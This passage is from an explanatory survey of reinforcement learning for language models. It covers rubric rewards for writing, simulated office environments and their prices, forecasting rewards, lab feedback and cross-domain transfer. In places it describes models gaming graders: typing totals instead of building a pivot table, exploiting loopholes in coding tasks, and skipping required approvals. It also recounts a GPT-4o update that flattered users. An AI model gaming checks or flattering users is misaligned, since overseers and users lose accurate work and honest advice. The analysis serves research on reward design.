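But the judge also missed an obvious change in sentence length. Sentences in the human stories averaged 17 words, while those in the model's stories grew from an average of 13 words before training to 27 afterwards. When the team added a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphing, the model's average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Adding such a program takes little effort, but it can only correct features that someone thought to count.

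The judge's ability limits this method. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the learned rubrics, it still ranked model writing above human writing for stories and Wikipedia articles, while stronger judges did not. RcRL's judge is a much smaller model from an earlier generation. It can tell which of its own stories is better, but it may not be able to recognise expert prose. If so, self-judgement would stop helping long before the model wrote at an expert level.

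### AI prose against professional prose

Blind comparisons of AI and human writing have produced contradictory headlines, largely because the studies used different kinds of readers. In the studies that Marco and colleagues review, ordinary readers preferred AI writing to that of average writers and even to Shakespeare's, while literary experts preferred professional writers' work to AI's.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts and general readers judge the same passages. They asked trained writers and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The models received the same instructions as the writers, along with examples of each author's work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. General readers chose the AI passage for writing quality 50%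 to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

After the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the experts switched to preferring the AI passages. By the study's estimates, experts chose the AI passage for its writing quality 58% of the time, and general readers did so 70% of the time. For fidelity to the author's style, they chose it 74% and 80% of the time, respectively. Readers as a whole preferred the quality of the AI passages for 28 of the 30 authors used in this training.

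This additional training was imitation, with no reward for good writing. A 2024 model could therefore already write short passages that experts liked, once it had been trained out of its usual voice. Results from an automatic detector suggest that this voice was quite uniform. The detector identified 97% of the passages from models that had only received instructions as AI-written, even though the passages came from three companies' models and imitated 50 authors. After the extra training, it identified 3%. The earlier passages were detectable partly because of their clichés, which also explained some of the experts' dislike.

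The result covers only part of what a professional writer does. Each passage was at most 450 words, was written from a detailed description of its content, and imitated another writer's voice. Turning such passages into a novel would take considerable human work, whose cost the researchers did not count. Imitating existing authors also cannot produce a new voice.

The models in that experiment are now at least two generations out of date. Meta's more recent scores put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 well below the human originals in fiction, but those scores come from a model judge using rubrics designed to find such a difference. The scores are better evidence of where current models fall short than of by how much. For example, models given no length limit tended to write sections two or three times as long as the originals.

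### Hard to grade, or low on the list?

Li, Jin and colleagues argue that writing lags because of the rewards used in training. In their view, standard RL could already train models to write superbly if the reward model recognised expert prose, but reward models trained on ordinary people's preferences share those people's limits. They add that the current emphasis on mathematics, code and software agents may make writing worse.

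Much of the evidence suggests that grading is the obstacle. General readers barely agree with one another, and strong judges prefer padded sections to the originals. In RcRL, training on a single criterion began to make the stories worse after about 100 steps. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a correct answer stays correct however long training continues.

Yet the experiments that made progress were small. RcRL used 200 prompts, and its runs took one to three days on modest hardware. Training a model on one author's works and generating a book's worth of text cost a median of $81. Meta improved its rubrics with a handful of papers. If experiments this small produce gains that readers notice, AI companies could probably do more, and part of the lag reflects their priorities.

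Companies do have a reason to care about writing, because *Rubric Curriculum RL* cites a figure that more than half of real use involves open-ended text. But their customers are mostly general readers, who already liked the AI passages at least as well as the professional ones. A company that trains on such readers' choices could work hard on writing and still produce prose that experts dislike. Some of the apparent neglect may therefore be effort to please general readers.

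Which explanation fits better probably depends on the kind of writing. For short pieces in an established style, expert examples are plentiful and experts agree fairly well, so lack of effort is the more convincing explanation. For long or original work, nobody has yet demonstrated a reward that stays reliable as training continues, and more effort might only teach models to exploit the judge better.

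A large company could test this by training its best model on criteria learned from expert prose, then asking independent experts to compare the model's writing blind with new work by professional writers. If the rubric scores kept rising but the experts' opinion of the writing did not improve, the problem would be the grading. None of the RL experiments on writing described here included that comparison. The only models whose writing experts preferred to that of trained writers had learned by imitation.

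## Rewards from simulated workplaces and from real outcomes

Office work often has a more definite result than a story, which a reader or a model has to judge. After a clerk files an expense report, a program can check whether the accounting system contains the right amounts. Developers can't let a model practise on a real company's accounts, so they build copies of the software. A copy, together with a task and a grader, makes a training environment, which a program can reset after every attempt.

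Some rewards come from real events instead of a simulated workplace. A forecast comes true or fails, a user approves or complains, or an instrument measures what a chemical reaction produced. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, but the result may take months to arrive, and it often reflects luck or taste as well as the quality of the work.

### One office task, from prompt to reward

Barber and Denain's essay for Epoch AI's newsletter draws on interviews and written answers from 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that supply them with environments. In one of its examples, the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel. A pivot table is a summary that Excel calculates from rows of raw data and can recalculate when they change. The grader compares the model's result with a reference solution. The figures and checks below are invented to show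 how this could work.

The environment opens a fresh workbook with five orders: two from the North ($1,200 and $300), two from the South ($800 and $200) and one from the East ($500). The model's task is to create a pivot table on a new sheet. The model receives a screenshot or a text description of the page and responds with an action, such as a click. The software carries out the action and returns the new screen state. This repeats until the model ends the attempt. A grading program then opens the saved workbook and checks for regional totals of $1,500, $1,000 and $500.

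A model could pass that check by adding up the orders itself and typing in three numbers. To catch this, the program can add $100 to a northern order, refresh the model's table and check whether the North's total rises to $1,600. It can also compare the order sheet with the original, in case the model damaged it. The table shows how the simple grader and the stricter one score four attempts.

| Attempt | Totals correct | Table updates | Orders intact | Reward for totals alone | Reward for passing all checks |
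|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the pivot table | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Types in the totals | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Counts orders instead of adding revenue | No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Builds the table but deletes the customers' names | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |

With the simple grader, the good attempt, the one with typed totals and the one with the damaged order sheet each have an advantage of +0.25. With the stricter grader, the good attempt has +0.75 and the others have −0.25. The model may take any route through the menus, since the program checks only the workbook's final contents.

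Sometimes the way a task is done matters as well as the result. An agent (a model that acts through software) might pay the right invoice without the approval that company rules require, and the final balance would still look correct. According to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026), Plato, a startup that simulates jobs in customer support, accounting and similar fields, checks both the result and whether the agent followed the rules. Plato claims that this stops agents from gaming the test.

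The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In programming tasks, for instance, a model may find the solution by looking at later versions of the same code. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision. A researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

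### Who builds the offices, and what they cost

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. Most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Former Epoch AI researchers founded one of them, Mechanize, to automate all computer work, starting with software development. Its simulated offices include email inboxes, code editors and the messaging program Slack, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing can quickly hire the professionals who write tasks. AI companies also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

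Barber and Denain collected the following prices.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex programming task | Up to $20,000 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks together usually cost more than the software. With 200 tasks at $500 each, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each task. Tasks also have to be replaced as the model improves. One person Barber and Denain interviewed suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

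Computing power adds to the cost of using a task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, for a total of $480, or $2,400 if a company uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize concludes that buying poor tasks to save a few hundred dollars is a false economy. The company sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion. An AI company that runs its own hardware may also pay less than $15 per million tokens. Other estimates vary widely. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader objected that $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task was at least ten times too low.

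Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, or about 28 for each of the 17,951 occupational tasks that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored. That sum is still small compared with the cost of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Money may therefore be less of a limit than supervision. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may, for example, have a language model write the tasks.

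Coding environments are still the most sought after, but environments now cover a wider range of occupations. Kourabi and Patel mention accounting, medicine, law, chip design, photography and music. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, summarising a report in The Atlantic, describes a fictional pillow manufacturer with salaries, performance reviews and office gossip. It also describes a simulated lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents.

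Such simulations now extend to finance. In August 2026 the startup Halluminate published a test with 88 problems that involve investigating a company before buying it. In one, according to Inc. Russia, the agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions. It also has to leave other provisions alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%. Agents missed necessary changes or relied on outdated figures.

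A program can check whether a contract contains the latest price. It is harder to grade whether the buyer should have accepted that price, and making the simulated office more realistic doesn't make it easier. Developers still rely on rubrics and model judges for that part of the work.

### Environments written by a model

Programming already has a cheaper way to make environments. Websites such as GitHub store code along with the history of its changes, often with tests. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the pipeline kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and every test passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original number. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $4 million to $43 million.

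He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, went further and had a language model invent the tasks. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and asked for eight puzzles on each. For every puzzle, the model wrote code to create examples of varying difficulty, turn them into questions and check the answers. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the path across a grid of numbers with the lowest total, and the checking code calculates that total. The model then reviewed the puzzles, and the researchers used a statistical test to remove those that did not become harder when the difficulty setting rose. This left 418 environments.

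The team generated 16,000 questions from them and used these to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model improved on two general reasoning tests and two mathematics tests.

| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

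The first result is less independent than it looks, because some of the keywords came from showing BIG-Bench Hard problems to the language model. On the Extra Hard version, always giving the most common answer would score 13.1%. Still, the mathematics scores rose even though the training included no mathematics data of that kind.

Training on a wider variety of environments helped. With the total number of questions held at about 16,000, training on 400 environments led to a score of 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25. Having the language model write code to check answers also worked better on this test than having it write the answers itself, which led to a score of 68.8%. The two approaches scored almost the same on the harder test.

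Generating a puzzle this way takes almost no human labour, so the method makes it cheaper to build environments whose rules fit into a short program. An office is harder to simulate. A language model can write a thousand emails, but someone who knows the work has to say which exceptions a claims department allows and which mistakes would matter. Programmers keep tests that check their code, but few offices keep records that include a test of whether each decision was right. Some companies are now buying the records that do exist. Stanciuc reports that micro1, an AI training company, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for practice environments.

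### Questions about the future

Even a faithful copy of a company can't show whether its new product will sell. To learn from what actually happens, developers can ask a model for the probability of a future event and reward it once the outcome is known. (Real shops run by AI and Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, also measure outcomes, but they are tests, not training.)

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign. A forecast of 70% gets a reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. Over many questions, a forecaster does best by giving the probability it actually estimates.

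On a single question, however, luck easily outweighs skill. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 60% and 70%.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward for 60% | Reward for 70% | Lead of the 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 60% | −0.16 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Event doesn't happen | 40% | −0.36 | −0.49 | −0.13 |
| Average | | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

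The overconfident forecast scores better 60% of the time but worse on average. It would take nearly 400 independent questions of this kind for the better forecast's lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

Here the choice of training algorithm can reverse the result. DeepSeek's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in a group of two, the higher-scoring forecast always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in their rewards. The 70% forecast therefore has an average advantage of +0.2, and training makes the model overconfident. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and gives the same forecast an average advantage of −0.005, so training moves slowly in the right direction.

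Developers can grade forecasts immediately by using questions that have already resolved, provided the answers are more recent than the model's pre-training text. The main danger is that the answer leaks to the model, for example through a search result updated after the event. The supply of separate events is also limited. The answers to a hundred questions about one election depend so heavily on the same chance events that a model may learn little more from them than from a few.

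Environments can replay recorded data in a similar way. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes a startup whose environments feed an agent live data, such as readings from wind farms and factories, and grade it by what happened. The startup says training on them raised an open model's rate of complete solutions on new tasks from 25.6% to 39.5%. Nobody had independently verified this figure.

Historical records are more useful for training models to make predictions than to make decisions. If a model would have stopped a turbine that the operators left running, the record doesn't show what would have happened if it had been stopped. A company's sales history likewise doesn't show what a different strategy would have earned. Forecasting may be part of good strategy, but a model rewarded for accurate forecasts isn't directly rewarded for making good choices.

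### What users reward

User feedback arrives much sooner than the outcomes of real events. A chatbot can collect a thumbs-up within seconds, and a programming tool can record within minutes whether the user keeps the suggested code. These signals cover the work that people want done, including writing and advice. But they measure whether the user liked the answer, which is not always the same as whether it helped.

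In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute the behaviour partly to RL on users' preferences.

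Collecting more ratings wouldn't have helped. Suppose people ask whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and 60% approve of a frank warning while 80% approve of encouragement. If the model gives each answer half the time, encouragement has an average advantage of +0.1 and the warning −0.1. A million ratings would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. The investors may find out a year later which advice was better, long after the model has been trained on their ratings.

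Users' later behaviour is better evidence, since a programmer who keeps a piece of code for a month has probably found it useful. But behaviour can mislead too, because people also return to products that waste their time. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that the systems already learning continuously from their users are feeds such as TikTok's, which can pick up someone's interests within minutes. He considers the same kind of learning borderline dangerous in a far more capable system that people talk to in private, and would prefer systems that remember past conversations without changing the model's parameters.

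### Experiments run by robots

Periodic Labs, a startup that wants to build an AI scientist, plans to use laboratory measurements as rewards because they don't depend on anyone's approval. According to Kourabi and Patel, a model will propose an idea, such as a new material, and test it in increasingly accurate simulators. The most promising candidates will go on to physical experiments. Running its own laboratory would give the company complete records of what went into each experiment. Published papers are a poorer source of data because they often report conflicting results, even for comparable measurements.

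Other companies have similar plans. Medra wants to fill a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and sell the data to AI developers. OpenAI has demonstrated GPT-5 proposing changes to a laboratory procedure, receiving the results and revising its proposals without human intervention. The demonstration is evidence that this cycle can run, but it isn't necessarily RL, because a model can use results in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

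Kourabi and Patel report that a biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours to days. Running enough experiments to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would cost about $2.7 billion at $500 each. Some physical processes respond quickly, and Kourabi and Patel cite furnace temperature control as an example, but adding more chips does not make cells grow faster.

Physical measurements can also mislead. A contaminated sample can make a good idea fail. A laboratory may measure something convenient, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, when the aim is to cure a disease. And if simulations are used to choose which candidates the robots test, a model can raise its score by finding materials that the simulations score too highly. Physical tests would expose those errors, but good candidates that the simulations had rejected would never be tested.

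### The arithmetic of delay

Delayed results limit how often training can update a model. R1-Zero's training updated the model after each round of 512 attempts. The table shows what a year of such training would look like if each round had to wait for its results, counting only the waiting time.

| Time to a result | Successive rounds per year | Attempts per year | Time for R1-Zero's 10,400 rounds |
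|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 3,153,600 | 1.6 billion | 29 hours |
| One day | 365 | 186,880 | 28 years |
| Ninety days | 4 | 2,048 | 2,560 years |

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, so the third column is also the maximum number of bits per year. The actual amount is lower unless the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 5%, a result carries about 0.29 bits on average, because failure was already likely.

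A company with enough money could run more attempts at once. With 1.3 million attempts in each ninety-day round, it would match R1-Zero's total in a year, but the model would still be updated only four times. That leaves little room for the repeated correction that happens in ordinary RL, where an updated model makes different attempts, some of which reveal new mistakes, and the next update corrects those.

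The company could also overlap the rounds by starting a new batch every day. Results would then arrive daily after the first ninety days, but each would come from a version of the model ninety updates old, and standard RL methods learn best from attempts by the current model. Kourabi and Patel describe a partial remedy in which the training program replaces the model's parameters while slow attempts are still running. This can double the number of updates in a given time, which helps when some attempts take an hour longer than others but hardly changes a delay of three months.

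### One bit for a million tokens

Long attempts take a lot of compute even if the grader responds at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Pre-training gives the model feedback on every token, while RL with a pass-or-fail grader may give it a single result at the end of a very long attempt. The following figures are the most feedback that RL can provide in that case.

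| Tokens per attempt | Maximum information per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 bits |
| 100,000 | 10 bits |
| 1 million | 1 bit |
| 100 million | 0.01 bits |

Ord estimates that one attempt at a task near the limit of what current models can do takes about a million tokens. RL on such tasks would then yield roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pre-training, and the ratio would keep falling as companies trained models for longer tasks.

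His paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* adds evidence from OpenAI's reasoning models. He finds that a company typically has to use 10,000 times as much computing in RL training to match the gain from using 100 times as much when a model answers. Early progress was fast because RL training started with very little computing, and increases of that size will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on how RL scales is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

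Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful each one is. Many of the bits in pre-training concern spelling, names and turns of phrase, and a single bit about whether a plan worked can be far more useful. R1-Zero's results on correctness contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, yet they were enough to produce its steep gain on AIME. Evidently, a small amount of information can improve a model a lot when the model already has most of the skill and has to learn when to use it.

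By the same reasoning, a model might learn from few examples, which would help most where each result is slow or expensive to obtain. Patel and Kourabi note that one stage of RL for the Qwen3 models used fewer than 4,000 questions. But the developers used a great deal of computing to select those questions, and the models attempted each one many times. A business can't launch the same product many times, so learning from few examples helps less with slow feedback than with a shortage of questions.

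Partial credit gives a model more feedback on a long task. A grader that checks ten stages of a project separately can supply up to ten bits of information instead of one, and the model can learn which stage went wrong. In a laboratory, the grader might first check that the experiment is well designed, then that the sample is correctly prepared. Kourabi and Patel suggest rubrics for judging such steps. But someone has to know which steps lead to success, and a scientist who takes an unusual route to a discovery might lose points at every stage before the last.

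If a computer can simulate a ninety-day process in ten seconds, training moves from the bottom row of the delay table to the top. Patel and Kourabi expect heavy investment in simulations of real equipment, called "digital twins". Simulations work best for processes that people already understand well. An accurate market simulator would have to predict how customers and competitors react, and a company that could do that would already have solved much of the strategic problem.

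### Lambert's doubts about very long tasks

In 2025, Lambert described himself as slightly pessimistic about extending RL to tasks with rare and distant rewards. At the time, training on mathematics and code used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, while the proposed tasks would use 1 million to 100 million. He expected RL to keep improving the skills it was already used to train, but doubted that rewarding only the final result would teach a model to run real experiments or devise complex strategies.

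One reason for his doubt is that the model may not learn which of its actions led to success. When one reward covers millions of tokens, training can reinforce many intermediate steps that had nothing to do with success, and developers would struggle to notice. RL also usually needs many attempts at similar problems, often run thousands at a time in simulators, but harder and more realistic tasks can't be repeated as often. He draws a comparison with complex robotics, where training on the final result alone is not the leading method.

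Lambert's example is OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI said it trained the system on tasks that required a web browser and programming tools. Lambert infers that this training made the model more reliable at the separate parts of the task, and that prompting and longer running times then produced the long reports. On this view, a model's success at long tasks does not prove that it was trained on their final results.

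He also gives the case for optimism. Researchers once expected that mathematics would need rewards for each step of a solution, but rewarding only the final answer worked better at scale. The same could happen with longer tasks if the algorithms can be made to handle distant rewards and attempts made by earlier versions of the model. The best models now often complete day-long software tasks, which is evidence against any claim that RL could not help with long work. His own claim was narrower, and models could have reached that level by training on shorter pieces of work.

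The difference affects the cost of automating whole jobs. One reader on Redwood Research's blog asked whether a model needs a month-long environment to learn to replace a month of work. It may not, if Lambert is right about how models become able to do long tasks. A company could train a model to read contracts, question witnesses and check figures in separate hour-long environments. The model would then have to combine those skills in a case that no environment had covered.

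## Does skill carry over from checkable tasks

A company that can't reliably grade a memo on entering a new market can still train its model on mathematics and code and hope that its memos improve too. Transfer is the effect that training on one kind of task has on performance at another. It can be negative, because training in one field may damage skills in others. Researchers measure transfer by testing a model in other fields before and after training it in one. The tests in the experiments below also have answer keys or fixed scoring rules, so the results show how far skill carries over between checkable tasks and are only indirect evidence about tasks like writing the memo.

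### Reinforcement compared with imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems by different methods. One copy learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned to imitate worked solutions with correct answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The team tested the copies on mathematics, other subjects that require reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and tasks that require little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation.

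| Average of four tests | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Imitation and RL did about equally well in mathematics, but on tasks that need little reasoning, imitation lowered the model's score by more than half, while RL raised it. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found the same advantage for RL. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

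A likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own attempts, so the model can improve without moving far from how it already writes. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did. On math problems, the words that RL shifted most included connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separately tested component skills such as calculating, listing every possible case and tracing a process step by step. Models trained with RL stayed balanced across these skills, while models trained by imitation improved sharply at one or two and often fell below the base model at listing cases and tracing processes.

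The gain in other reasoning is less impressive than it looks. About two-thirds of it comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same base model on the same test. With that starting score, the average gain would be about 10 points instead of 21. The 10.7% score may be low because base models often fail to give answers in the form a grader expects. If so, some of the gain came from learning that form, which is useful but isn't an improvement in planning.

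### Four fields and a hundred games

Mathematics may also benefit from training in other fields. In *When Domains Interact* (February 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems from one field: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The science problems were multiple-choice, the logic problems involved islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table gives the change in each test score during training, in percentage points.

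| Training field | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the four fields raised the mathematics score by about 20 points, and training on problems about lying islanders helped almost as much as training on mathematics itself. But scores on logic and puzzles improved greatly only when the model trained on the same kind of problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training, which almost any RL could bring out, but had little practice with these logic problems and puzzles.

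The science results suggest that some of the transfer comes from the model learning to give answers the grader can read. The test questions have four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. The model started at around 10%, probably because the grader couldn't read many of its answers. Its score rose to 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, which are clear improvements but still worse than guessing.

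Later training can also undo earlier gains. In a separate evaluation of the finished models, the copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%, whereas a copy trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. Mixing the fields avoided most of the damage. A copy trained on all three together scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, compared with 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1% for copies trained on each field alone.

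Games are further from school subjects. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) turned hundreds of games into text, with maps drawn in symbols, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of them. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on 100 difficult math problems and on 100 programming problems. All the copies then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated tasks in areas such as algebra, graphs and geometry.

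| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games also raised accuracy on problems that were not game-like, from 48.5% to 58.1% in a version of the test with shorter answers. But the game-trained copy's lead over the math-trained copy is small, and each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might reverse the order. The math-trained copy also had only 100 problems to learn from, and its training reward soon levelled off.

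Learning to play games helped the model with short, self-contained puzzles but had no measurable effect on competition mathematics or software repair. On recent mathematics competitions, the model scored 78.6% before training and 78.4% after. On two tests of repairing real software, one score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% and the other rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, but either change could be due to chance.

### The same training, opposite results

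In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported a test of whether such results depend on the model. They trained two models on the same 48,000 math problems, taken from the data that Huan and colleagues had used. One was again Qwen3-14B-Base. The other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Each training run took 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

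| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
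| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma on only four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Some of the difference may come from their starting points, since Gemma had less to learn about answering questions. Gemma also improved little in mathematics, so it had less new skill to carry over.

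Even the same model doesn't always respond to RL in the same way. Huan and colleagues' RL-trained Qwen model gained slightly on IFEval, from 69.2% to 70.0%, while the one Cheng and colleagues trained on problems from the same source lost almost 7 points. The training runs must have differed in other ways, because Huan and colleagues' model also reached 55.7% on AIME 2024.

One of the failed ToolUse answers shows how a habit from training can do harm. The prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, and the correct response was a single request to a search tool. The base model made that request and stopped. After math training, the model made the same request but kept going, inventing the rest of the exchange and repeating its calls, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

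Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data improved Qwen's programming and, more surprisingly, its mathematics. It scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after training on math alone. But its ToolUse and IFEval scores were slightly lower still.

Imitation again did more damage than RL. After imitating solutions by Qwen3-32B, the Qwen model got worse on ten of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma got worse on all 14. Cheng and colleagues think the Qwen model lost less because its teacher came from the same family and solved problems in similar ways. But imitation also gave the Qwen model its best scores on AIME 2024 (63.0%) and GPQA-Diamond (56.1%).

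### Keeping some strategies and dropping others

Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after RL training on math, with 16 attempts per question each time. They had a language model describe the main strategy of every attempt and group the attempts that used the same one. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, and the trained model used the most efficient of them in all 16 attempts.

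Yet 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that RL invented those strategies, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 44% of sets of 16 attempts (0.95^16).

Cheng and colleagues explain both findings with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. During training, RL makes the strategies that solve the training problems more likely. For a new problem, the strategies that survive are those with the most support from the training problems, counting similar problems more heavily. If training continues to its limit, all other strategies disappear, and the survivors keep their original proportions. If the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, then:

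success after RL = (base probability of surviving strategies that solve the new problem) / (base probability of all surviving strategies)

Suppose the base model, on a new problem, chooses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and training favours A and B. C's probability falls to zero, and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.8, raises A to 0.625 and B to 0.375. The effect on the success rate depends on which strategies solve the problem.

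| Strategies that solve the new problem | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 |

The training is the same in every row, so the model can show both transfer and forgetting from the same data. The model also explains why two base models might respond differently, since they start with different preferences and may treat different problems as similar. Imitation is riskier in this model because it keeps only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher's solutions all used A, B would disappear too, even though it also solves the training problems.

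One programming question, which asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list, gave a result similar to the last row. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first to save time. After training on mathematics and code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program was too slow. But on a question about switching on lamps, the same training raised the number of correct attempts from 0 to 74.

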